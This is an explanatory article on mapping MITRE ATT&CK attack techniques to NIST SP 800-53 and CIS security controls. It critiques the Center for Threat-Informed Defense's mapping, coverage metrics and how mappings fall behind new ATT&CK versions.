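# Mapping ATT&amp;CK techniques to security control catalogs such as NIST SP 800-53

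## ATT&amp;CK, control catalogs and what a mapping between them says

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalog of the ways attackers break into computer systems and what they do once inside. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it. NIST SP 800-53 is a public catalog of controls, the numbered safeguards that organisations put in place to protect such systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, maintains it. A mapping between the two catalogs is a list of pairs, each linking a control to an attack technique it is relevant to. One such list, the MITRE mapping, comes from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

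Organisations use mappings mainly to decide which controls to adopt first. SP 800-53 contains far more controls than most organisations can adopt at once, and a mapping seems to offer a way to rank them by how many techniques they bear on, or by whether they bear on the techniques a likely attacker favours. An AI developer could try ranking controls this way to keep attackers from copying its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whether the ranking is meaningful depends on what it means for a mapping to pair a technique with a control, and understanding that requires knowing how each catalog works.

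### The structure of ATT&CK

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside a Windows network. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The current version, 20, came out on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Smaller parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

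A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action. MITRE's list of tactics runs from Reconnaissance and Initial Access through Credential Access and Lateral Movement (getting from one machine to the next) to Exfiltration, the theft of data, and Impact, the manipulation or destruction of data and systems. A technique is a way to reach such a goal. One technique for gaining credentials is T1110 Brute Force, the systematic guessing of passwords, and it has four sub-techniques:

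- T1110.001 Password Guessing: the attacker tries one password after another on a live login.
- T1110.002 Password Cracking: the attacker has already stolen password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords, and works out the originals on its own machines.
- T1110.003 Password Spraying: the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.
- T1110.004 Credential Stuffing: the attacker tries pairs of user name and password that leaked from other services.

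Procedures sit below these and describe what a particular attacker did in a particular case. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2017), the ATT&CK entry for T1110, lists 26 groups, campaigns and pieces of software under procedures. One is a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to guess credentials for remote logins. A procedure often combines several techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into a running process and read passwords from its memory.

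Most of this material comes from public reports of incidents, and some from research into new methods of attack, so a technique listed in ATT&CK has been seen in use or shown to work. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents are never made public. A technique's absence from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that attackers do not use it.

ATT&CK also lists its own countermeasures, called mitigations. Strom and colleagues define them as security concepts and classes of technology, rather than specific products, that can prevent a technique from succeeding. There are 44 mitigations for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so each has to be broad. Brute Force has four: Account Use Policies, Multi-factor Authentication, Password Policies and User Account Management. The advice under Multi-factor Authentication is to use it, including on internet-facing services where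 possible. The Password Policies entry only refers readers to NIST's guidelines. An auditor could not check a company against instructions this short, which is much of the reason for mapping ATT&CK to a fuller catalog.

### The structure of NIST SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the fifth revision of SP 800-53, groups its controls into 20 families, including Access Control (AC), Audit and Accountability (AU) and Physical and Environmental Protection (PE). The latest release, 5.2.0 (August 2025), added one control and two control enhancements.

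A control is a short statement of what an organisation must do or bring about. For instance, AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts requires a limit on consecutive failed logons within a certain period, and an automatic response, such as locking the account, when a user exceeds it. Earlier revisions of SP 800-53 assigned each control to "the organization" or "the information system". Revision 5 dropped those words, which NIST says makes the controls outcome-based.

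Many controls have enhancements, which are numbered additions that make them stronger or more specific. AC-6 is Least Privilege, the rule that users get no more access than they need, and its first enhancement, AC-6(1), concerns access to security functions. Controls and enhancements may contain parameters, values that NIST leaves for the organisation to set. AC-7 has several, including the number of failed logons and the period in which they are counted. AC-6(1) leaves open who may have access, to which security functions and to which security-relevant information. FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, sets some parameters in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. For AC-6(1), it sets the functions to all those not publicly accessible and the information to all that is not publicly available, but leaves the cloud provider to name the people. FedRAMP sometimes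 adds a condition where NIST left no parameter. For example, IA-2(1) requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, and FedRAMP's guidance adds that the method must resist phishing.

No system needs the whole catalog. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, contains baselines, which are sets of controls that serve as the starting requirement for a class of systems. The Low, Moderate and High security baselines correspond to how much harm a breach of the system would do. The account management controls show how the three build on each other. According to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing, AC-2 itself is in all three. Its enhancements AC-2(1) to AC-2(5), which include disabling accounts and logging users out when idle, start at Moderate. AC-2(12), which covers monitoring accounts for atypical use, appears only in High. AC-2(7), on privileged user accounts,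 is in none of them, so an organisation that wants it must add it.

Adding it would be tailoring, which means adjusting a baseline to a particular system. Tailoring also includes removing controls that don't apply, replacing one control with another that does the same job, and setting parameters. An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions that somebody has made for a whole technology or threat and published for others to reuse.

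The CIS Controls, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are a shorter and more prescriptive catalog. Version 8 has 153 required actions, called safeguards, which CIS ranks in three cumulative Implementation Groups so that a small organisation knows where to begin.

### Why the two kinds of list do not fit together by themselves

Choosing a NIST baseline starts with the harm a breach would do, and the baseline level alone doesn't show how an attacker would get in. ATT&CK provides that information, which is why joining the two is attractive. But they have different purposes. Strom and colleagues stress that ATT&CK keeps to the attacker's perspective and follows real-world use. SP 800-53 describes an organisation's duties, including the duty under CA-2 to assess whether its controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

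Each list has entries with no counterpart in the other. All but one of the 20 NIST families open with a control on policy and procedures. CM-1, the one for configuration management, requires the organisation to write a policy, put an official in charge of it and review it at set intervals. An auditor can verify this quickly, but the control doesn't stop any specific ATT&CK technique. Conversely, attackers who have entered a network commonly run ipconfig, a standard Windows command that displays network settings. ATT&CK lists this under System Network Configuration Discovery. Administrators run the same command every day, so blocking it is hardly practical, and alerts on every use would overwhelm the people who read them. Strom and colleagues accept that some techniques may have no possible mitigation.

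The entries also differ in breadth. A control like AC-6 bears on many techniques, whereas a sub-technique such as Password Cracking is narrower than any control, so whoever maps them has to choose the level at which to pair them. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) discusses this choice for SP 800-53. Mapping to the 20 families would be quick but of little use to readers, while mapping at the lowest level may take more time than is available and give more detail than readers want.

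The catalogs also change at different speeds. MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year, so a mapping made for one version starts to go out of date about six months later. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Between versions 19 and 20, the Enterprise part gained a net five techniques and four sub-techniques.

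### What a pair can mean

IR 8477, NIST's guide to mapping its publications to other documents, begins with the problem that many existing mappings pair two items without indicating how they are related. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a mapping that pairs some standard's "Identity Governance" control with AC-2. The reader cannot tell whether the two are equivalent, one is a prerequisite of the other, or they merely overlap. The final version, published in February 2024, defines four styles of relationship so that mappings can specify this.

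The most basic style of mapping is the concept crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. The mapper can add that the first is an *example of* how to achieve the second (other ways exist), that it is *integral to* the second (no other way exists), or that it *precedes* the second (it must come first but is not part of it). A set theory mapping records whether the content of one item is a subset or superset of the other's, equals it, intersects with it or has no relationship to it. A structural mapping records parent and child, as with AC-6 and AC-6(1), or T1110 and T1110.001. Any of these styles can be converted to a crosswalk by deleting the labels, but restoring the labels means redoing the mapping.

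None of the labels quite suits a control and an attack technique. NIST designed the supportive style for things that an organisation wants to achieve, and an attack technique such as Brute Force is not one of them. A set theory mapping would show almost no overlap between the two. The supportive style works if one rewrites the technique as a goal, such as "stop brute force". Account lockout is then an example of a way to reach that goal, since multi-factor authentication is another. Generating audit records (AU-12) precedes reviewing them for signs of guessing (AU-6). Scarfone and colleagues allow custom styles and concede that their approach offers no way to map the components of a technology to catalogued threats and countermeasures.

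Publishers of ATT&CK mappings use their own verbs, and a single verb can cover several kinds of relationship between a control and a technique. For example, four controls might be mapped to Brute Force. Multi-factor authentication prevents a guessed password from being enough. Lockout limits the number of guesses. Audit review detects the attempt, perhaps after it has succeeded. Account management only supports the others, by keeping the list of accounts short and current. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Use Cases*, a pair in its collection conveys "at least partial protection from, detection of, or response to" the technique, and all four controls could meet that standard.

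Two entries from the same collection show how much these claims vary. Under the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1110.001 Password Guessing*, one Microsoft security feature "may detect" successful and failed guessing from the time between attempts and similar signs, while another "may provide recommendations" to turn on multi-factor authentication, which stop no attacks until an administrator acts on them. Under the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1110 Brute Force*, a password policy control for cloud providers simply "mitigates" the technique. The comment justifying this pairing repeats ATT&CK's own advice on account lockout almost word for word, so the pairing adds little independent judgement.

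Even a pair with a precise verb omits how strong the effect is and which settings it depends on. In *Account Use Policies*, the mitigation that includes lockout, MITRE suggests locking an account for a period such as 15 minutes after three to five failed attempts. An organisation that sets the AC-7 limit at 500 attempts still has AC-7 in place, and the pair linking AC-7 to Brute Force does not change. If the limit is too strict, an attacker can lock everyone out on purpose.

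MITRE lists Account Use Policies as a mitigation for password guessing, password spraying and credential stuffing, but not for password cracking, which happens on the attacker's own machines, where no lockout applies. Because an ATT&CK technique inherits the mitigations of its sub-techniques, a reader who looks only at Brute Force (T1110) sees the mitigation but not that it leaves out one of the four sub-techniques. The three listed pairs also have the same form, although the control probably does much less against spraying than against guessing, since attackers spread their guesses over many accounts largely to stay under the lockout limit.

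A mapped pair also doesn't show whether the control works alone. For example, a mapping may list AU-6 (audit record review) beside a technique without mentioning AU-12 (audit record generation), even though audit review detects nothing without records.

NIST warns readers not to assume equivalence from the mappings it publishes between SP 800-53 and other frameworks, and says the analysis behind them "can be subjective". Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers write down who will use the mapping, for what purpose and how exhaustive it is meant to be. They also recommend giving a reason for every pair and having other experts review a sample to reduce individual bias. They advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because including tenuous ones would add so many pairs that the mapping would lose its value.

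### Coverage

The usual way to sum up a mapping is coverage, the share of a set of techniques that have at least one mapped control in place:

coverage = (techniques with at least one mapped control in place) ÷ (all techniques in the set)

The following invented mapping pairs a set of three techniques with a catalog of two controls. Valid Accounts is the ATT&CK technique of logging in with real credentials.

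| Technique | AC-7, account lockout | IA-2(1), multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Brute Force | mapped | mapped |
| Valid Accounts | not mapped | mapped |
| System Network Configuration Discovery | not mapped | not mapped |

An organisation with only AC-7 has a coverage of one third. With IA-2(1), its coverage is two thirds, whether or not it also has AC-7. The third technique has no mapped control, so no selection of controls from this catalog can reach 100%.

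Coverage measures only whether a technique has a mapped control, so a second control on the same technique doesn't raise it, however much that control strengthens the defence. Someone choosing by coverage who had already chosen IA-2(1) would see no gain from adding AC-7. But IA-2(1) applies only to privileged accounts, so without AC-7 an attacker could make unlimited guesses at ordinary users' passwords.

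The result also depends on whether one counts techniques or sub-techniques. Replacing Brute Force in the table with its four sub-techniques increases the set to six. If AC-7 pairs with the three sub-techniques that MITRE lists for lockout, the coverage from AC-7 alone rises from one third to one half, although the defences have not changed. The finer count also shows that AC-7 leaves Password Cracking uncovered.

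Strom and colleagues warned early on against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. They consider it unrealistic to cover every technique, or even every procedure within a technique. An organisation that records each use of ipconfig may believe it has dealt with System Network Configuration Discovery, but an attacker can get the same information from a PowerShell command. More recently, *Blog Posts* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describe a similar problem in detection. In a case study based on the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, high technique coverage hid the fact that the detection rules would miss some implementations of those techniques.

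## MITRE's mapping from ATT&amp;CK to NIST SP 800-53

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group in which MITRE works with companies and non-profits, released the first version of the MITRE mapping in December 2020. Its partners on the project were AttackIQ, a company that sells tests of security defences, the Center for Internet Security and the bank JPMorgan Chase. MITRE said the mapping contained over 6,300 pairs of techniques and controls. According to the Center's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, the aim was to give organisations a basic mapping to start from, so that they could spend their time on the threats in their own environment.

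Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* reports that Jon Baker, then the Center's director of research and development, warned that such mappings are "often error prone and difficult to maintain". Both problems have affected the Center's own mapping.

### From a technique to its controls

The mappers chose the NIST controls within the project's scope, read the mitigations that ATT&CK lists for each technique, looked for controls that would implement each mitigation, and then reviewed the resulting pairs. The mitigations make it easier to link controls to techniques because they describe defences, as controls do, and ATT&CK already assigns them to particular techniques.

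For example, in its data for ATT&CK version 9, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense pairs T1110 Brute Force with 14 controls. Each pair has the verb "protects" but no note or grade, so readers have to work out which mitigation led to which control. The table below reconstructs those links from MITRE's advice under each of the four mitigations for Brute Force and from what the controls require.

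| ATT&CK mitigation | Advice for Brute Force | Controls it probably led to |
|---|---|---|
| Account Use Policies | Lock accounts after repeated failures; block logins from unapproved devices and locations | AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts, AC-20 Use of External Systems |
| Multi-factor Authentication | Require a second proof of identity | IA-2 Identification and Authentication (Organizational Users), IA-11 Re-authentication |
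| Password Policies | Follow NIST's guidelines | IA-5 Authenticator Management, CM-2 Baseline Configuration, CM-6 Configuration Settings |
| User Account Management | Reset accounts whose credentials have leaked | AC-2 Account Management, AC-3 Access Enforcement, AC-5 Separation of Duties, AC-6 Least Privilege, IA-4 Identifier Management |
| None | | CA-7 Continuous Monitoring, SI-4 System Monitoring |

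The mapping to AC-7 is the clearest, because the mitigation and the control both deal with account lockout. But the pair doesn't distinguish between the responses NIST allows, which differ in how much they hinder an attacker. Besides lockout, NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, mentions a secret question, a CAPTCHA and a restriction to certain network addresses.

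Other pairs are harder to justify. AC-5 keeps one person from holding two roles that ought to check each other, such as running a system and auditing it. This doesn't stop anyone from guessing a password, but at most limits what the attacker can do with the account afterwards. Much the same is true of AC-6. So some of the 14 controls make guessing harder and others reduce the damage after a successful guess, but the mapping uses the same verb for both. CA-7 and SI-4 are about monitoring systems, so they don't follow from any of the four mitigations.

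AC-7 is paired with 16 techniques and sub-techniques, including all four sub-techniques of Brute Force. One of these is Password Cracking, which a lockout can't prevent. The mappers went beyond ATT&CK's own mitigations here, and the pair is almost certainly wrong. Elsewhere, in a comment on a Microsoft network alert, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense excludes Password Cracking because it "is performed offline".

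The mappers most likely copied the parent technique's controls to its sub-techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1110 Brute Force Mappings* lists 14 pairs each for Password Guessing, Password Cracking and Credential Stuffing in the version 10.1 data. The Center's *T1110.001 Password Guessing Mappings*, from version 14.1, lists the same 14 controls that Brute Force had in version 9. The sub-technique rows for Brute Force therefore add no information to the mapping.

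The mapping also pairs AC-7 with Modify Authentication Process and three of its sub-techniques. In one of these, Domain Controller Authentication, attackers tamper with the server that checks passwords for a Windows network. An attacker who can do that has usually got past the login already, so a limit on failed logons does little to prevent it. The pairs with remote login services such as SSH are much easier to justify, because attackers do guess passwords there.

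### What the scope rules leave out

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* limits the mapping to technical and operational controls that mitigate a technique, such as blocking USB devices or backing up data, and controls that support such mitigation. It excludes policies, procedures and non-technical measures, such as writing a backup policy or locking a computer in a room.

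The mapping excludes policy controls such as CM-1, which makes little difference to users. It also covers only whole controls and no control enhancements, which matters much more. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* counts 131 controls and enhancements in that family, and the mapping uses 18 of them. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* counts 102, of which the mapping uses 12.

Multi-factor authentication is an example of the detail lost in the mapping. ATT&CK recommends it against Brute Force, and the natural NIST counterpart is IA-2. But IA-2 itself requires only that an organisation identify and authenticate each user, which it can do with passwords alone. The requirement for a second factor is in the enhancements IA-2(1), for privileged accounts, and IA-2(2), for all others. An organisation without multi-factor authentication can therefore implement IA-2 and get credit for it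 against Brute Force.

The same rule makes the mapping a poor guide to differences between baselines. The Low, Moderate and High versions of AC-2 Account Management differ mostly in their enhancements, so the mapping gives all three the same pairs.

Controls that only monitor attackers are also out of scope. The Center gives IR-5 Incident Monitoring as an example, because it detects incidents but doesn't mitigate them. Vulnerability scanning (RA-5 in the mapping, but misnumbered RA-4 in the scope document) is in scope, because it can lead an organisation to fix a weakness before an attacker uses it. This distinction is thin, because scanning only helps if someone applies the patch, and an analyst who finds password guessing in the audit records can likewise block the attacker before a guess succeeds. The Center also disregards deterrence, the possibility that attackers change their behaviour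 because they think somebody is watching.

On top of these general rules, the Center excluded nine of the 20 NIST families entirely:

| Excluded family | The Center's reason | A control that falls out |
|---|---|---|
| AT Awareness and Training | General awareness, not mitigation of a specific threat | AT-2 Literacy Training and Awareness |
| AU Audit and Accountability | Detects successful attacks | AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting |
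| IR Incident Response | Detects incidents | IR-4 Incident Handling |
| MA Maintenance | Procedural | MA-5 Maintenance Personnel |
| PE Physical and Environmental Protection | Concerns physical space | PE-3 Physical Access Control |
| PL Planning | High-level plans | PL-8 Security and Privacy Architectures |
| PM Program Management | Organisation-wide programmes | PM-12 Insider Threat Program |
| PS Personnel Security | Procedural management of individuals | PS-3 Personnel Screening |
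| PT Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency | Procedural | PT-2 Authority to Process Personally Identifiable Information |

Several of these controls affect what attackers can do. ATT&CK lists User Training as a mitigation for phishing and other techniques, so excluding the AT family drops a link that ATT&CK provides. Personnel screening and insider threat programmes address data theft by employees, and physical access control addresses people carrying data out of the building. ATT&CK has a sub-technique for removing data on a portable device, Exfiltration over USB. The mapping pairs it with AC-16, which covers labelling data so that systems can restrict where it goes, but cannot pair it with a physical access control.

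The scope rules also exclude techniques for which ATT&CK's only mitigation is Pre-compromise, a label for things attackers do before they gain access, such as researching a target or buying servers. This removes most of the techniques in the Reconnaissance and Resource Development tactics. The rules also exclude techniques aimed at routers, switches and other network devices. MITRE had added those techniques to ATT&CK on 27 October 2020, only weeks before the mapping came out.

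A control can therefore lack pairs either because the mappers found no technique it mitigates or because they never examined it. The data don't distinguish between these cases, so a user who ranks controls by their number of pairs would put personnel screening at zero, along with controls that really do nothing against attackers.

### How the pairs divide among the families

The figure of 6,300 pairs is not a good measure of the mapping's size. Version 1.0 covered both Revision 4 and Revision 5 of SP 800-53, and MITRE's announcement doesn't break the figure down by revision. That version also contained mistakes. According to the release notes in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *attack-control-framework-mappings*, version 1.1 removed "erroneous mappings to control enhancements" and version 1.2 removed duplicates. Version 1.3, for Revision 5, removed the policy controls and dealt with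 controls that NIST had withdrawn.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 4,191 pairs for Revision 5 with ATT&CK version 8.2 and 5,047 with version 14.1, an increase of a fifth. The table shows how both totals divide among the control families.

| Family | Pairs, ATT&CK 8.2 | Pairs, ATT&CK 14.1 | Controls with pairs, ATT&CK 14.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC Access Control | 1,075 | 1,328 | 18 |
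| CM Configuration Management | 946 | 1,120 | 9 |
| SI System and Information Integrity | 926, including SR | 1,085 | 12 |
| SC System and Communications Protection | 420 | 513 | 31 |
| IA Identification and Authentication | 305 | 353 | 10 |
| CA Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | 250 | 277 | 4 |
| SA System and Services Acquisition | 88 | 126 | 10 |
| RA Risk Assessment | 114 | 122 | 3 |
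| CP Contingency Planning | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| SR Supply Chain Risk Management | counted under SI | 52 | 4 |
| MP Media Protection | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| PL Planning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4,191 | 5,047 | 107 |

In the version 14.1 data, three families (AC, CM and SI) account for 70% of the pairs with 39 of the 107 controls. The average Configuration Management control has 124 pairs and the average System and Communications Protection control has 17. Pair counts measure how many techniques a control bears on, so this difference doesn't show that configuration management is seven times as useful. CM-6 Configuration Settings covers the secure settings of every product an organisation runs, so it bears on any technique that some setting could hinder. SC-41 Port and I/O Device Access, which lets an organisation disable USB ports, bears on few techniques but can block one of them completely. Rankings computed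 from the mapping therefore favour broad controls.

Broad controls also make different techniques look alike. In the version 14.1 data, the mapping gives the same seven controls to Data Obfuscation, in which attackers disguise their network traffic, and to all three of its sub-techniques. It gives the same seven to Scheduled Transfer, where attackers send stolen data at times when it blends in with normal traffic, and to Data Transfer Size Limits, where they send it in small pieces to avoid alarms. The seven are AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement, CA-7, CM-2, CM-6, SC-7 Boundary Protection, SI-3 Malicious Code Protection and SI-4. A defender would configure these controls differently for each technique, but the mapping doesn't cover configuration. To detect small transfers, for instance, an organisation would have to configure SC-7 or SI-4 to add up traffic over days, because an alarm on single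 large transfers would miss them.

In a few places, similar techniques have surprisingly different controls. Two of the five sub-techniques under ATT&CK's technique for scripts that run at startup or login are an example. In the version 14.1 data, Network Logon Script is mapped to seven controls, including SI-4 and CM-6. Logon Script (Windows) is mapped to AC-17 Remote Access and CM-7 Least Functionality, neither of which is among those seven. Part of the difference may come from ATT&CK's mitigations for the two. But monitoring, which SI-4 covers, should help about equally against both, and an organisation that relied on SI-4 would appear to be covered only against Network Logon Script.

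### Where the data depart from the rules

The mappers did not always keep to their own scope. The two Planning pairs in the version 8.2 data belong to an excluded family, and no longer appear in version 14.1. The version 12.1 data includes a pair for IR-5, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense itself uses as an example of an out-of-scope control. The Center's *NIST 800-53 Incident Response Capability Group* links IR-5 to Email Hiding Rules, a sub-technique in which an attacker who controls a mailbox sets it to hide certain messages, such as security alerts, from the owner. One stray pair hardly affects the totals, but it suggests that nobody checked the finished data against the list of excluded families.

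The mappings have departed further from the rule excluding network devices. They pair AC-7 with Network Device Authentication. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-16*, which uses ATT&CK version 16.1, pairs that control with the theft of configuration data from network devices and with both of its sub-techniques. These pairs are useful because attackers target routers. But the scope document still describes the exclusion, so a reader can't tell whether the mappers have covered network devices systematically or only in places.

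SI-4 System Monitoring is the most consequential departure. In the version 16.1 data, it is mapped to 375 techniques and sub-techniques, according to Open Security Architecture's *SI-04 Information System Monitoring Tools And Techniques*, a third-party reference that uses MITRE's data. That is more than half of Enterprise ATT&CK, even using version 20's larger total, so an organisation could implement this one control and report coverage above 50%.

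Many of these pairs should not exist under the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's rule on monitoring. NIST's discussion of SI-4, as it appears in the Center's *NIST 800-53 SI-4*, describes the output of system monitoring as input to continuous monitoring and incident response. The Center gives a similar reason for leaving out IR-5.

It's reasonable to say that SI-4 mitigates techniques that depend on recognisable network traffic. The guidance that Open Security Architecture reproduces for SI-4 lists intrusion prevention systems and anti-malware software among the monitoring tools, and these can block an attack as well as report it. The argument fails for Password Cracking, which is among the 375 but happens where the organisation's monitoring tools cannot detect it.

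As a result, the mapping treats detection oddly. SI-4 and CA-7 are paired with many techniques because their families are in scope. AU-6 and AU-12, which review and generate the records that much monitoring depends on, have no pairs because their family is excluded. Someone who chose controls by their pairs would have a reason to buy monitoring tools but not to collect the logs.

In the version 16.1 data, a control "mitigates" a technique, which is a more definite claim than the older data's "protects." The pairs still lack written reasons, so a reader who doubts that SI-4 mitigates Password Cracking has no argument to examine. By contrast, the Center's mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalog of cloud security controls, includes comments on its pairs.

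### Keeping the mapping current

A mapping can go out of date when either catalog changes. According to the notes to the July 2021 release (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2021), the mappers worked from the September 2020 text of Revision 5. NIST updated that text in December 2020, but the mappers had not yet evaluated the update by the July release.

ATT&CK changes more often. The Center has published mappings for versions 8.1, 8.2, 9, 10, 12.1, 14.1 and 16.1, tending to skip every other release. Tiffany Bergeron, who leads the Center's mapping work, reports in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (2024) that MITRE added 107 techniques and modified 480 between versions 9 and 16, over about three and a half years. The count came from an update to the Center's mapping for Amazon's cloud services, which had stayed on version 9 until then.

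Some changes to ATT&CK do not require mappers to reassess which controls apply to a technique. In version 16, for example, MITRE reorganised the labels for cloud platforms and removed those for Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace, which changed the entries for techniques but not the attacks they describe. A new or rewritten mitigation can require reassessment, because the mappers used mitigations to find the controls.

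The Center has built tools to sort out which changes matter. ATT&CK Sync is a website that lists every difference between two versions of ATT&CK. The Center has also built it into the Mappings Editor, the program its staff use to write mappings. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes the procedure. A mapper loads an existing mapping and picks the ATT&CK version to update to. The Editor flags each pair whose technique has changed and shows whether the change affects the technique's number, name, description or mitigations. The mapper then decides whether the pair still holds and marks it as done.

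This removes much of the clerical work, but people still have to make the judgements. The flags also cover only existing pairs, so when a technique is new to ATT&CK, somebody has to go through its mitigations and match them to controls.

In December 2024 the Center committed to releasing one updated mapping every six weeks. Bergeron listed seven mappings to update, including the SP 800-53 mapping, which was then at version 14.1. At that rate, updating all seven takes 42 weeks. MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK about every 26 weeks, so a mapping would usually be out of date before its next update even if the Center kept to the schedule.

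### How far the mapping lags behind ATT&CK

The newest version of the MITRE mapping uses ATT&CK 16.1. MITRE released version 16 on 31 October 2024, so the mapping is four major versions and almost two years behind version 20. The Center's mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix, which MITRE (2026) announced in January, uses the more recent version 17.1.

Other publishers' work uses the same version. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalog that combines requirements from many standards, used the MITRE mapping to link its own controls to ATT&CK. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), dated 27 March, is labeled 16.1, although version 18 was already current. The document also inherits the mapping's weaknesses. Its entry for Data Obfuscation has seven rows, one for each of the seven NIST controls above. One control on secure configuration appears twice, apparently because the Secure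 Controls Framework treats CM-2 and CM-6 as a single control. All seven rows have the relationship "intersects with" and the strength 3, so these labels don't distinguish stronger links from weaker ones, although they follow NIST's set theory style and look like the result of an assessment.

Some of the changes since version 16 are changes of name. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The version 16.1 data pairs SI-4 with 131 techniques under Defense Evasion. An organisation that reports its coverage by tactic can't compare those figures with the current ATT&CK until it has reassigned all 131 techniques.

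Some technique numbers have been removed too. One of the 131 is T1562.001, in which attackers turn off security software. According to Hermes Codex, a security blog, version 19 merged it into a new technique, T1685 Disable or Modify Tools. The attack hasn't changed, so the old pairings with controls probably still make sense. But software that matches the mapping to current threat reports by number will find no controls for T1685, and may show one of the most common attack techniques as a gap in the defences.

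Users can repair this kind of damage themselves. Open Security Architecture has done so in newer entries such as *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, which describes its pairs as "made for ATT&CK 16.1 and carried to v20.0". The entry lists 165 techniques for AC-5 and sorts them under the current tactics, with 32 in Stealth and 27 in Defense Impairment.

Techniques that MITRE has added since the old pairs were made still have no mapped controls when those pairs are carried forward. Version 20 added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to Enterprise ATT&CK, according to MITRE. An organisation measuring its coverage against version 20 can count these techniques as uncovered, which may understate its defences, or leave them out and report on a set of attacks from 2024. It can also map them itself, although the Center intended to save organisations that work.

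## The CIS Community Defense Model

The MITRE mapping contains thousands of pairs but no advice on which controls to adopt first. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), one of MITRE's partners on that project, had tried to give such advice for its own catalog, the CIS Controls. It published the first version of its Community Defense Model in July 2020, five months before the MITRE mapping came out (CIS, 2020). The model maps CIS Safeguards to ATT&CK techniques and counts how many techniques a given set of Safeguards defends against. CIS uses these counts as evidence that organizations should start with one particular small set of Safeguards.

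### The Implementation Groups

When CIS built the model, its catalog contained more than 170 Safeguards. In *Introducing the Community Defense Model*, Curtis Dukes, the CIS executive responsible for the Controls, writes that most organisations don't need all the Safeguards and that many had asked what to do first. The experts who maintain the Controls responded by sorting the Safeguards into three Implementation Groups (IGs). A CIS handout gives the size and purpose of each group in version 8 of the Controls.

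| Group | Safeguards added | Running total | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | 56 | Organisations with little security expertise, against general, untargeted attacks |
| IG2 | 74 | 130 | Organisations that run IT for several departments with different levels of risk |
| IG3 | 23 | 153 | Organisations with security specialists and sensitive data, against sophisticated attacks |

According to CIS, the experts sorted the Safeguards by difficulty and cost. CIS's *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)*, written for version 8.1, lists more factors, including an organisation's size, the types of data it holds and the threats it faces, but not the number of ATT&CK techniques a Safeguard addresses. CIS created the groups first and built the model afterwards to check them. In *Behind the Community Defense Model with the Center for Internet Security (CIS)*, an interview with the security company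 Tripwire, Dukes said the model "exists to provide the data behind the prioritization of the Controls".

CIS therefore used its own mapping to evaluate its own selection of Safeguards. The results may still be correct, but a harder test would compare IG1 with other sets of 56 Safeguards that cost about the same. CIS's headline figures don't include that comparison.

Dukes intended the model to show how strong a defence IG1 provides and to help organisations choose further Safeguards from IG2 and IG3, where costs can rise sharply.

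### From threat reports to percentages

CIS started with reports on real incidents. For version 1.0, it relied mainly on the 2019 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual analysis of security breaches, and chose five attack types from it: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, insider and privilege misuse, and targeted intrusions. Version 2.0, released in September 2021, kept these five but used the 2020 edition and more sources, which Dukes put at 35. CIS also used data from the information-sharing centre it runs for US state and local governments, according to Government Technology's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades*.

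CIS then expressed each attack type as an attack pattern, the set of techniques that attackers use at each stage. A pattern for ransomware would include techniques for entering a network (such as phishing), spreading through it, and encrypting the victim's files, which ATT&CK calls Data Encrypted for Impact. Because a pattern draws on many incidents, a single attack may not use every technique in it.

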